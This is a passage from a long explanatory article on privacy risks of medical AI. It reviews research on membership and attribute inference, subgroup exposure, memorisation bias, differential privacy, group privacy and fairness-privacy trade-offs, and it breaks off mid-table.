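Knolle's team took the 1% of records with the highest attack AUC in a dataset and compared each subgroup's share of those records with its share of the whole dataset. Black patients, for example, were 31% more common among the most exposed emergency department records than in the dataset overall. This means that about 1.3% of Black patients' records were in the top 1%, compared with the 1% expected if exposure were unrelated to subgroup.

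| Subgroup | Over-representation in the top 1% | Share of the subgroup's records in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department: Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency department: patients on Medicaid | +126% | 2.3% |
| Emergency department: patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Mammograms: benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Mammograms: finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Mammograms: almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
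| Mammograms: extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |

A record from a Medicaid patient is more than twice as likely as the average record to be among the most exposed, but the last column shows that nearly 98% of these records are not. The clinical differences in the mammograms are much larger than these demographic ones. They are also more surprising, because the models learned only to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings. Images with suspicious findings evidently contain something that makes a model memorize them.

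Most of the differences were statistically significant. However, the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because the test treats mammograms of the same woman as independent records. The top 1% is also a relative measure, so a record in it may still be fairly safe if the dataset has little leakage.

Small groups were over-represented most often. The large excesses occurred mostly in groups with less than 20% of a dataset's records, and the correlation between group size and over-representation was weak to moderate. Knolle and colleagues conclude that group size at least partly explains the differences. They did not compare the models' error rates between subgroups, so their audit cannot show whether the models are also least accurate for the people they expose.

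### Does a model expose the patients whose traits it encodes?

Imaging models pick up patients' sex, age and race from scans, even when not trained to. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a set of tools for detecting this, reports that illness does not fully explain it, because the traits remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. However, only about a third of the informative detection methods agreed in a typical case. Bias and exposure could be linked because a model that encodes a patient's group might use it as a shortcut to biased predictions and might also make the patient easier to recognise.

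Askari and Golnari tested that idea on chest X-rays. They used three encoders, which are large networks that others had trained to turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images and text, DINOv2 on general images and RAD-DINO on radiology images. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier, or head, on the embeddings. For each configuration, they trained 200 heads, each on half of 10,500 patients, and used the same measure as Knolle's team, attack AUC.

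They then measured how clearly each patient's embedding revealed the patient's sex, race and age band. A separate linear classifier predicted these traits, and the patient's score was the probability it assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for how common that answer was. The embeddings contained a lot of demographic information. On CheXpert, the classifier's AUC was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race.

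Patients with more strongly encoded traits were no more exposed. Askari and Golnari tested whether any association was small enough to ignore, because a non-significant correlation could simply reflect too little data. They required the 95% confidence interval of the correlation to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. They also required encoding to explain less than an additional 1% of the variation in exposure after accounting for the number of records and findings, the size of the patient's group and how unusual the embedding was. All 72 tests on CheXpert met both conditions, and no correlation was stronger than 0.035.

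On a second dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health, 22 of 28 tests met the first condition. The six exceptions all concerned age in fully trained networks. In those tests, stronger encoding was associated with lower exposure, the opposite of what the shortcut idea predicts.

### Removing demographic information

Askari and Golnari also used a mathematical method called LEACE to alter the CheXpert embeddings so that a linear classifier could no longer predict sex, race or age well from them, and then retrained the heads. The results below are for the heads that were small neural networks. Each gap is the difference between a group's underdiagnosis rate and that of the largest age group or of white patients.

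| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack AUC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Gap for patients under 40 (percentage points) | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Gap for patients aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Gap for Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Leakage stayed the same while the age gaps narrowed. If bias against younger patients had caused the leakage, reducing that bias by two-thirds, as happened with BiomedCLIP, should have affected the attack. The change did not help everyone, since BiomedCLIP went from underdiagnosing patients over 80 slightly less than the largest age group to underdiagnosing them slightly more. The reduction in the gap for Black patients could be due to chance. Overall diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

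The removal was incomplete, because a more flexible classifier could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.994. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what would happen if the information were fully removed. The attack AUC in the table is also an average over all records. If Knolle's team is right, that average could stay the same even if some patients became more exposed and others less.

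### What did affect leakage

The design of the head mattered far more than demographics. Askari and Golnari varied the width of the network and the number of epochs, meaning passes through the training data. These are their results for RAD-DINO on CheXpert:

| Head | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Network with 8 units, 30 epochs | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0% |
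| Network with 64 units, 30 epochs | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| Network with 512 units, 5 epochs | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Network with 512 units, 30 epochs | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

The last two rows show the same network after shorter and longer training. The longer training raised the share of highly exposed patients from 3% to 59%, but the network diagnosed equally well, so this memorisation did not help new patients.

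The attack AUC of 0.907 is an average, so average attack success is not always low. Several differences may explain why it is much higher than the averages in Knolle's audit. Each head was trained on about 5,000 patients, compared with about 32,000 for each of Knolle's CheXpert models, and for a fixed time with no check for overfitting. RAD-DINO's original training also included CheXpert images, so Askari and Golnari treat its results on that dataset as an upper bound.

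Within a given model, the more exposed patients tended to have more findings on their X-rays, rarer findings, or embeddings with few close neighbours. The number of findings explained up to 12% of the variation in exposure and the other two features up to about 6%. All the measured features together left at least 70% of the variation unexplained when the score did not depend on the number of records, so they cannot be used to predict reliably which patients a model will expose.

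### Do the two audits conflict?

Knolle's team found certain groups over-represented among the most exposed records, while Askari and Golnari found that demographic encoding made no difference. Both findings can be true because a patient's encoding score measures how easily a classifier can tell which group the patient belongs to, not how small that group is. Askari and Golnari also adjust for group size in their regression before they consider encoding, so an effect of size alone would not show up in their result.

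A group can also be over-represented because more of its members have unusual records. Suppose that a subgroup supplies 10% of a dataset's records, and that a record's chance of being in the top 1% depends only on whether it is unusual:

| | Unusual records | Chance of top 1%, unusual | Chance of top 1%, ordinary | Share of all the group's records in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 20% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
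| Everyone else | 5% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The subgroup appears in the top 1% more than twice as often as its size would suggest, about the same excess as for Medicaid patients in the emergency department data. But equally unusual records are equally exposed, whichever group they come from. An auditor who counted the patients from each group would therefore see a disparity that disappears after adjusting for how unusual each record is.

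Neither audit establishes that this happened. They used different models, and the Medicaid result comes from emergency department records, which Askari and Golnari did not study. Askari and Golnari also caution that their findings may not hold when a hospital retrains the encoder itself, uses other kinds of images or trains with differential privacy.

In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized* (2026), Boenisch, Floca and colleagues audited medical foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, after further training on patient images. For each image they tested, they compared its loss in a model trained with it and in an otherwise identical model trained without it. They found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset, but the rarest class of image was not the most memorised. An image's visual distinctiveness contributed to memorisation beyond the effect of rarity. This is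 evidence against the simplest version of the group-size argument, in which exposure always rises as the group shrinks.

Little evidence so far suggests that a model exposes patients because it is biased against their group. Askari and Golnari reduced one form of bias without reducing leakage. In at least some datasets, small groups have more than their share of highly exposed records, but how unusual a record is and how the model is trained seem to matter more.

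### Guessing a diagnosis from a health-record model

A model can reveal more about patients than their membership in its training data. Some foundation models learn from sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and can generate the rest of a patient's record when given the start. In one form of attribute inference, an attacker could enter what they already know about a patient and see whether the model's output includes a diagnosis the patient has kept private.

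Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tried this on EHRMamba2, a model trained on public hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset. They removed codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and generated many continuations for each patient. They then flagged patients if more than 30% of their continuations contained the diagnosis.

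| Type of diagnosis | AUC, age only | AUC, 10 codes | AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age learns almost nothing from the model, but the model's guesses improve as the attacker supplies more of the record. Given 50 codes from the record, the model was right 72% of the time when it flagged a patient as having a mental health condition, although only 6% of patients had one. It flagged only about one in nine of the patients with such a condition.

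As with any attribute inference, correct guesses do not prove memorisation. In one case, the prompt contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also suspect. In another, the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni's team considers the second kind of case more worrying because the prompt contained no clear basis for the prediction.

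To test whether the model had memorized a particular patient or learned a general pattern, the team changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone. If a small change in age makes the predicted diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorized that patient. In the two cases the team describes in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction held for patients of similar age, which suggests a general pattern. The test is only a rough guide because age can be medically relevant. Comparing models trained with and without the patient's record would be a more direct test, but it requires retraining.

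Tests with rare codes gave mixed results. The team prompted the model with a patient's age and a code that appeared only once in the training data. Two codes led to confident predictions of sensitive diagnoses, but those codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already make the sensitive diagnosis nearly explicit. The team also ran separate tests on patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset, because a patient in this group would be easier to identify if the model had memorised their data.

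The team's membership attack on 10,000 records found no significant difference between records used to train the model and records that were not. This result is an average of the kind Knolle's team warns about, so the model could still expose a few patients badly.

Models trained on doctors' notes can leak information about their training data even when leakage is averaged across patients. In *De-identification is not enough* (2024), researchers removed identifying details from notes and trained a classifier to assign diagnosis codes to them. A membership attack, which tries to infer whether a record was in the training data, reached an AUC of 0.79. Cutting each note to under half its maximum length lowered the AUC only to 0.76 and made the classifier less accurate.

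### Recognising a person from a scan

Re-identification from images doesn't depend on whether a model was trained on the patient. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022) describes a network trained to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. An attacker who has a named patient's X-ray could use such a network to find the same patient in a public dataset, along with any information attached to the image. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings from existing foundation models can also be used to match retinal scans from the same person, with only a small classifier trained on top. A shared encoder can therefore help identify people whose records were never in its training data.

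News reports disagree about what one widely repeated figure, 94%, measures. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) quotes a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* as reporting re-identification rates of up to 94% from retinal images. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* describes the 94% as the accuracy with which models predicted demographic traits, and mentions re-identification as a separate finding. The difference is large, since knowing that a scan belongs to a woman in her sixties leaves millions of candidates. In the commentary, Santos and colleagues stress this distinction and argue that identifying someone usually takes deliberate effort and a lot of outside data.

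### Audits, access and simpler models

Knolle and colleagues recommend that developers report how often attacks succeed against each patient, or against each record if the data do not identify patients. TUM adds that they should do this before releasing a model. Small models require only modest computing time. The team estimates that repeating all its experiments would take about 900 hours on one graphics processor, or just over five weeks. Training hundreds of copies of a large generative model is infeasible, so the team calls for approximations that need less computation.

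Only someone with the training data can carry out such an audit. Outsiders can attack the finished model, and *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) does this with an existing clinical language model. The attack gives a baseline for the model as a whole, but it can't show how including a particular patient changed the model, because outsiders have no second model that differs in whether that patient was in the training data.

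An audit has to keep all of a patient's records together when dividing the data. Knolle's team first divided the data by record, so some models meant to be trained without a patient's data had trained on other, similar images of that patient. They then behaved more like the models trained with the patient's data, and the audit underestimated the risk.

The team also recommends strictly controlling who can use a vulnerable model. Limiting the number of queries would achieve little, because the basic attack needs only one query about the patient, which looks like ordinary use. The team's other main recommendation is differential privacy with a guarantee that covers each patient rather than each record. When the team trained models at an epsilon of 1 per record, some patients were more exposed than the guarantee for a single record would allow. Knolle told Physics World that hospitals have not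 widely adopted such protection.

Askari and Golnari suggest that hospitals building on an existing encoder take the simpler step of using a linear head or stopping training earlier. This barely reduced accuracy on CheXpert, though BiomedCLIP's diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02 on the second dataset. The step lowers exposure but does not eliminate it. With RAD-DINO's linear head, about 150 of the 10,500 patients in the audit (1.4%) still had an attack AUC of at least 0.9.

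## What harm follows when a model exposes a patient or a group?

If an attacker recognises one of the 150 or so patients whom RAD-DINO's linear head still exposed, the attacker learns that her X-ray was in CheXpert, and so that she once had a chest X-ray at Stanford Hospital. The attacker probably knew this already, because the attack requires a copy of that X-ray.

The same discovery would be serious with other training data. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A routine blood test doesn't by itself show that someone has cancer, but an attacker who can tell that someone's test was in that model's training data learns that the person has or had cancer. Knolle told Physics World that the risk grows as the training cohort becomes more specific. If a model were trained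 on a whole population, the attacker would learn little more than that the person belongs to that population.

### What an attacker needs, and how sure the answer is

An attacker must already hold the patient's record, which limits the harm. Ghassemi, who co-wrote Tonekaboni's study of health-record models, told MIT News that there is little risk if an attacker must already hold a dozen of the patient's laboratory results. This is a good argument for a general hospital model, but it is weaker for a model trained only on cancer patients, because learning that a patient was in the training data reveals more than the blood values do.

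Some attackers may not need a membership attack because they can access the training data directly. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a 2023 survey of practitioners, found that about half of the participants let outsiders see their models' outputs. In some of the cases where a membership attack was feasible, the training data were accessible too.

In TUM's announcement, Knolle gives the hypothetical example of a former cancer patient who applies for private insurance years after her treatment. An attacker has discovered that her records were used to train a tumour model, the insurer learns of this, and she pays more without ever finding out why. There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a membership attack on a medical model against a real patient. But a patient in her position wouldn't know it had happened, so the absence of known cases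 is only weak reassurance.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. In their view, a serious attack must be able to reveal something sensitive, work on an accurate model that isn't overfitted, be right at least 95% of the time when it answers "member", and require a practical amount of computation. They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 were reliable enough, and no attack met all the conditions.

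Their test of reliability includes the chance that the person was in the training data to begin with, p. The probability that an answer of "member" is correct is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this to a highly exposed patient, with an attack AUC of 0.98, and a typical one, with 0.51. The false-positive rate is 0.1%.

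| Chance of membership before the attack | After a positive answer, exposed patient | After a positive answer, typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 11% |
| 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.11% |

The attack barely changes an attacker's estimate of whether a typical patient was in the data, but it raises the estimate for the exposed patient from 1% to 81%. Jebreel's team would still call that unreliable, because she could plausibly deny having been in the data. Deniability is less useful against an insurer than against a public accusation, because an insurer can base a premium on a probability without proving anything.

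The review's other objections apply only partly to the medical audits. It rates attacks that need two or more extra models as too computationally demanding, but the attack on the published chest X-ray models used one existing model and trained none. It also judges attacks by their results over whole datasets, which can hide a few badly exposed patients. Jebreel and colleagues point out that when the training data cover only part of a population, several people may match what the attacker knows about the target. This argument is strong when the attacker knows only age and sex, but much weaker when the attacker has the X-ray itself.

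### A harm that needs no attacker

A patient's old records can also affect her care even when nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (September 2026), Knolle and colleagues studied people who contribute records to a model and later return as patients. One person's electrocardiograms or X-rays look alike over the years. If a model has memorised the old ones, a new one may partly cue the model to recall them and shift the prediction towards the patient's earlier state of health. The team calls this shift memorisation bias.

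| Dataset | Records | Patients | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-ECG | 799,981 electrocardiograms | 161,332 | Vision transformer |
| HEEDB | 10,457,413 electrocardiograms | 1,802,104 | Vision transformer |
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,522 chest X-rays | 61,868 | Convolutional network |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Random forest |

For each patient with enough follow-up, the team chose a point in time at which to split the records. The earlier, "historical" records were available for training, and the later, "future" records were used only for testing. Wherever possible, the team chose the point so that the future records would include a condition missing from the history. For each dataset, 100 of the team's 200 models were trained on a given patient's history and 100 were not.

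The team used a statistical test to compare the predictions of those two sets of models for every future record. All four datasets contained records whose predictions differed by more than chance would explain. When the team divided the models at random instead, the test flagged no records. Most changes were small, but some predicted probabilities moved by more than 70 percentage points.

On the emergency department data, the team compared three kinds of model:

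| | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future records affected, of 65,402 | 1,469 (2.25%) | 25 (0.04%) | 83 (0.13%) |
| Historical records affected | 93.5% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Largest change on a future record (percentage points) | 16.7 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| AUC on new patients | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.834 |

The neural network was as accurate as the random forest but affected about one-eighteenth as many future records. A hospital could therefore have avoided most of this bias without losing accuracy by choosing a different model. With images, a larger network may worsen the bias. *Memorisation Bias* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, found that a network with 80 million parameters affected many more patients in a collection of retinal scans than one with 1.5 million.

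The effect fades with time, but not always completely. In HEEDB, which spans the 1980s to 2025, the team found significant changes in predictions for electrocardiograms recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Few patients have such long histories, so these estimates are based on fewer records.

### Missed diagnoses in returning patients

The team tested whether the shifts affect diagnosis by setting a cut-off for each condition and counting correct decisions. Sensitivity is the true-positive rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

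Compared with models that had not been trained on these patients' histories, models that had were significantly less sensitive when the patients returned with a new condition, but significantly more sensitive and specific when they returned unchanged. Suppose a model reports a heart attack when its predicted probability is at least 30%, and a woman with three normal electrocardiograms in the training data returns with a heart attack. A model trained without her records gives 35% and detects it, while one that memorised her normal results gives 25% and misses it. If she had returned healthy, the same shift would have made a correct answer more likely.

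The team describes the number of missed diagnoses in its simulation as modest. The comparison covers only future records on which the team had already detected memorisation, and the team split the records to increase the number of new conditions. The results show the direction of the effect, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many diagnoses it would miss. The simulation also left out the doctor, who might catch the model's mistake or accept it.

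An ordinary clinical trial could miss the problem. Most patients return in much the same state of health, so the model might appear to work especially well for returning patients if the trial pooled them all. To detect the problem, researchers would have to analyse returning patients with new conditions separately.

Screening programmes are an obvious place for this harm, because most people in them have a series of healthy records before any disease appears. Knolle's team notes that Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. No one has shown that this model has memorisation bias.

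Excluding patients whose data trained a model from AI-assisted diagnosis would protect them, but the hospital would need to know who they are, and de-identification removes that information. A list of these patients shared between developers and hospitals would itself reveal whose data was used. As training sets approach the size of the whole population, hardly anyone would be left to diagnose with the model.

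Differential privacy avoids this problem if it protects patients rather than records. With protection per record, the team still found a substantial share of affected future records at an epsilon of 1. With protection per patient, it found none in MIMIC-ECG at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100, two at 1,000, and none in HEEDB at any setting. An epsilon of 1,000 gives no useful guarantee, so actual memorisation was again far below the proven limit. To protect each patient, the team kept only their latest historical record, which removed about 70% of the training records.

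The team did not compare subgroups, so nobody yet knows whether memorisation bias affects small groups more, even though small groups are more exposed to membership attacks in some datasets.

### What differential privacy does not cover

A model that perfectly protects every contributor's privacy could still harm people by revealing something true about their group. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that differential privacy does not prevent harms that would occur with or without the person's own data.

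Smoking is the usual example of harm that comes from a study's findings rather than from leaked data. In 1954, Hammond and Horn published the first statistics linking cigarettes to deaths from lung cancer. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) considers a smoker born after 1980 who pays higher insurance premiums because of that link. The premiums harm her, but the study can't have leaked her data, because she had not been born. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about a smoker who did take part. His premiums would have risen even without his record, since the study would still have found that smoking causes cancer.

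It would be different if the insurer learned from his record in the study that he already had cancer. Differential privacy limits that kind of disclosure. A rule strict enough to also stop the insurer from inferring his risk from the study's findings would have forbidden the researchers to publish that smoking causes cancer. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) therefore doesn't count such inferences as breaches of confidentiality, though it accepts that they can be harmful. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) argues that data-protection rules should make the same exception.

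Facts about a very small group get some protection, but it weakens as the group grows, because epsilon adds up across people as it does across one person's records. At an epsilon of 0.1 per person, a family of four has a joint epsilon of 0.4, which is still strong protection. The joint epsilon is 5 for the 50 patients with the blood disorder and 40 for a community of 400, which gives effectively no protection. Genetic data are harder to protect even within a family, because one person's genome contains information about close relatives who may never have agreed to share theirs.

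### The Havasupai case

Between 1990 and 1994, about 400 members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University. According to Biomedical Odyssey's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024), the tribe wanted to know why more than half of its people had type 2 diabetes. Members later discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, which the university's Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. Some of the work contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins.

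The tribe banned the university's employees from its reservation in 2003, according to a New York Times story reposted as *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit* (2010). The geneticist in charge maintained that she had permission for the wider research. Tribal members sued in 2004. Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* lists their complaints as lack of informed consent, civil rights violations, unapproved use of data and breach of medical confidentiality. The university settled in April 2010. It agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, according to Mello and Wolf's *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010). It also returned the samples.

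The tribe's lawyer called the settlement a significant sum for a case "in which no physical harm is claimed", according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Lawsuits over Arizona tribe blood samples settled* (2010). Much of the injury was to the tribe as a whole. A study of inbreeding among the Havasupai concerns every member, including those who gave no blood. Removing the donors' names would not have changed that, and neither would differential privacy if the researchers had reported a rate for the whole tribe.

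The Havasupai case is imperfect evidence about prediction models because it involved no model and the legal dispute was largely about consent. *Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling, 2011) presents it as a cautionary tale about donors who learn years later of uses that nobody disclosed to them. The parties settled, so no court decided which of the harms the law would recognise.

### Can a group have privacy of its own?

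Some philosophers think that protecting individuals is not enough. Floridi, in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, argues that a group can have privacy beyond that of its individual members. Taylor (2016), in *Safety in Numbers?*, argues that making individuals unidentifiable does not solve the problem for groups.

The Havasupai knew they were a group and could go to court together. *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (Mittelstadt, 2017) discusses groups that an algorithm creates, whose members may not know they belong to one. A readmission model might treat patients over 70 with low haemoglobin and two winter admissions as alike, and nobody would represent them. Mittelstadt proposes weighing the privacy of such groups as a third interest, alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

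The main objection is that medicine has to learn how groups differ. A readmission model that left out the blood disorder would underestimate the risk for patients who have it, and the hospital would miss people who needed follow-up. An absolute right to stop others from drawing conclusions about one's group would rule out most medical research. Floridi himself sees a conflict between the duty to respect human rights and the duty to improve human welfare, and considers medicine an obvious case.

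The Havasupai case suggests a narrower claim, that the harm comes from uses a group has not agreed to. The tribe had asked for research into diabetes among its members, and it objected to uses beyond what it had agreed to. A hospital can use the higher readmission rate to arrange an early check-up, and an insurer can use the same rate to raise a premium. No amount of noise added during training can allow the first use and prevent the second. Doing so requires rules about who may use the model and for what, and some way for the people affected to influence those rules.

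### Would exposed groups withhold their data?

Knolle's team raises the possibility of a vicious cycle. Minority patients may come to distrust models that expose them and serve them badly, so they contribute fewer records, and the models then have even less to learn from. Knolle has told Physics World that he fears such an outcome. The steps have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence |
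|---|---|
| Models expose small groups more | Partial: small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed records, but the correlation with size was weak to moderate |
| Patients learn of this and lose trust | None from medical models |
| They withhold their records | One related case, the Havasupai |
| Models then serve their group worse | Partial: fewer records make estimates less certain, but small numbers don't explain all group bias |

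The Havasupai did withdraw, by banning the university's staff and recovering their samples. But they were responding to a misuse of their blood that they had discovered, and patients might never discover a membership attack. One tribe's response also can't show how often patients elsewhere would withdraw. To test the middle steps, researchers would need to compare how many patients from each group agree to share records before and after they learn about the risk.

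If 25 of the 50 patients with the blood disorder withheld their records, the standard error of the group's estimated readmission rate would rise from about 7 percentage points to 10. In the simple model with one rate per subgroup, each remaining record would make up 4% of the evidence instead of 2%, so the patients who stayed would become somewhat easier to recognise.

Memorisation bias gives patients another reason to withhold their records, besides the risk of attack. A patient who keeps her record out of the training data avoids the risk that the model memorises it and then misses her diagnosis, while the resulting loss of accuracy is spread over everyone with her condition. Withholding could therefore make sense for each of the 50 but leave them all worse off if they all did it. Per-patient protection would remove much of that incentive, provided the noise did not make the model much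 less accurate for them.

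## Does making a model fairer make it leak more?

The readmission model misses half of the returns among patients with the blood disorder. To fix this, the hospitals could retrain it under a fairness constraint, a rule that limits how much its error rates differ between subgroups. The new model would probably fit those 50 patients' records more closely, which can make a record easier to recognise. The hospitals might then serve this small group better but also expose its members.

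Chang and Shokri (2020) tested for this effect in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, and later studies start from their results. They generated 2,500 artificial records, each with two numerical features, and used half for training. A fifth of the records belonged to a minority group. The two possible outcomes were equally common in the majority, but only a tenth of the minority had the negative one. The training set therefore contained about 25 minority records with the negative outcome, or 2% of the total. An ordinary neural network correctly predicted 42% of new records of this kind, compared with 85% of majority records with the same outcome.

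The constraint was a relaxed form of equalized odds. The fairness gap, Δ, is the largest difference between two groups' error rates among records with the same outcome:

Δ is the largest difference in error rate between any two groups, comparing only patients with the same true outcome: Δ = max over y, g and g′ of | Pr(Ŷ ≠ y | A = g, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ ≠ y | A = g′, Y = y) |. Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the true outcome, and A is the patient's group.

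Training must bring Δ on the training data below a chosen tolerance, which was 0.001 at the strictest setting. Chang and Shokri did this with a method called reductions. It trains a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the errors that break the constraint, and then picks one of them at random for each prediction.

They then ran a membership attack with a separate loss threshold for each subgroup. In the smallest subgroup, the constraint raised the attack's accuracy from 61.8% to 69.2% (guessing would score 50%). In the other three subgroups, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Because thresholds chosen this way exaggerate the risk in small subgroups, the increase is more reliable than either accuracy figure. They also measured memorisation, the change in a record's loss caused by training on it, which doubled to 0.58. For one of the most exposed records,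 attack accuracy rose from 63% to 93%.

The attack's accuracy in the smallest subgroup rose only when the constraint applied to the errors the model was making there. It stayed at about 60% under equal opportunity, which sets no condition on records with a negative outcome, but rose to 68% under a constraint on false positives alone.

### Fair on the training data, unfair on new data

On the training data, the strictest constraint reduced the fairness gap from 0.373 to 0.001. On new data, the gap only fell from 0.430 to 0.275. The accuracy figures for records with the negative outcome show why:

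| | Minority, training | Minority, new | Majority, training | Majority, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 47.8% | 41.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| With the constraint | 81.2% | 53.8% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

Accuracy for the minority rose by 33 percentage points on the training records but by only 12 on new ones, so most of the apparent gain in fairness came from memorisation. If the hospitals checked equalized odds only on the training records, they would conclude that the model was fair, but next year's patients would still get very unequal predictions. The 12-point gain is a real benefit, though, and it fits Feldman's theory that memorising a rare example sometimes helps a model predict similar new ones.

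Chang and Shokri repeated the experiment with decision trees on three real datasets, none of them medical. For each dataset and trait, the table shows results for the subgroup they call "unprivileged", roughly the one the model predicts worst. The gap is the largest difference in training accuracy between two groups with the same outcome, measured before the fairness constraint is applied.

| Data and trait | Gap (percentage points) | Attack accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on new people, before and after |
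|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, age | 5.5 | 61.1%, 64.4% | 53.3%, 54.6% |
| Criminal defendants, race | 12.8 | 61.1%, 64.8% | 42.2%, 50.3% |
| Criminal defendants, sex | 9.5 | 56.9%, 59.1% | 70.6%, 70.8% |
| Law students, race | 26.7 | 71.1%, 81.8% | 10.8%, 11.8% |
| Law students, sex | 3.1 | 72.4%, 78.8% | 18.0%, 17.8% |

The risk rose in every case, but only the defendants grouped by race gained much accuracy. The risk rose most for law students grouped by race. The "unprivileged" subgroup there is small because its outcome is rare. Its members belong to the racial group that makes up 84% of the students, apparently white students, so the label doesn't indicate social disadvantage. The model became fairer to them on new data mainly because its accuracy for students of other races with the same outcome fell from 28.6% to 23.3%, which narrowed the gap.

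Some of the extra leakage may come from the training method rather than from fairness. Reductions combines several trees, and a combination can fit the training data more closely than one tree. For law students grouped by sex, the ordinary tree had a fairness gap of 0.035, already within the constraint's tolerance of 0.1. Training under that constraint still raised accuracy on the training records from 95.9% to 97.6%. Fairness can't easily explain this closer fit, since the constraint required no change. Comparing the result with an equally large combination of trees trained without a constraint would separate the two effects.

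### A method that lowers the risk

In the same paper, a different way of meeting the same fairness criterion reduced leakage. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its predictions afterwards, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. These are the results on the artificial data:

| | No constraint | Constraint during training | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
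| Smallest subgroup: attack accuracy | 63.9% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Smallest subgroup: accuracy on new records | 39.1% | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| Majority, same outcome: accuracy on new records | 84.7% | 79.2% | 47.9% |

Post-processing equalized error rates by making predictions much worse for the majority, much like the hospital that withdraws flags at random. The smallest subgroup's privacy risk fell, but its predictions became barely more accurate.

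The protection also depends on how the hospitals share the model. The adjustment changes only the predictions, so the original model has still memorised as much as before. An attacker who can only query a hospital's server sees the adjusted predictions, but someone who downloads the model may be able to remove the adjustment and attack the original.

### Why later studies found fair models safer

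Tian, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about standard attacks in *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023). They extended that work to attribute inference in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025). Both papers mainly use photographs of faces. In the main experiment, the team trained neural networks to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, using nine pictures of one sex for every picture of the other. They then made the model fairer by blending examples from the two groups during training.

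| | Biased model | Fair model | Attacker sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at recognising smiles | 87.6% | 90.5% | |
| Difference in equalized odds (percentage points) | 21.7 | 5.6 | |
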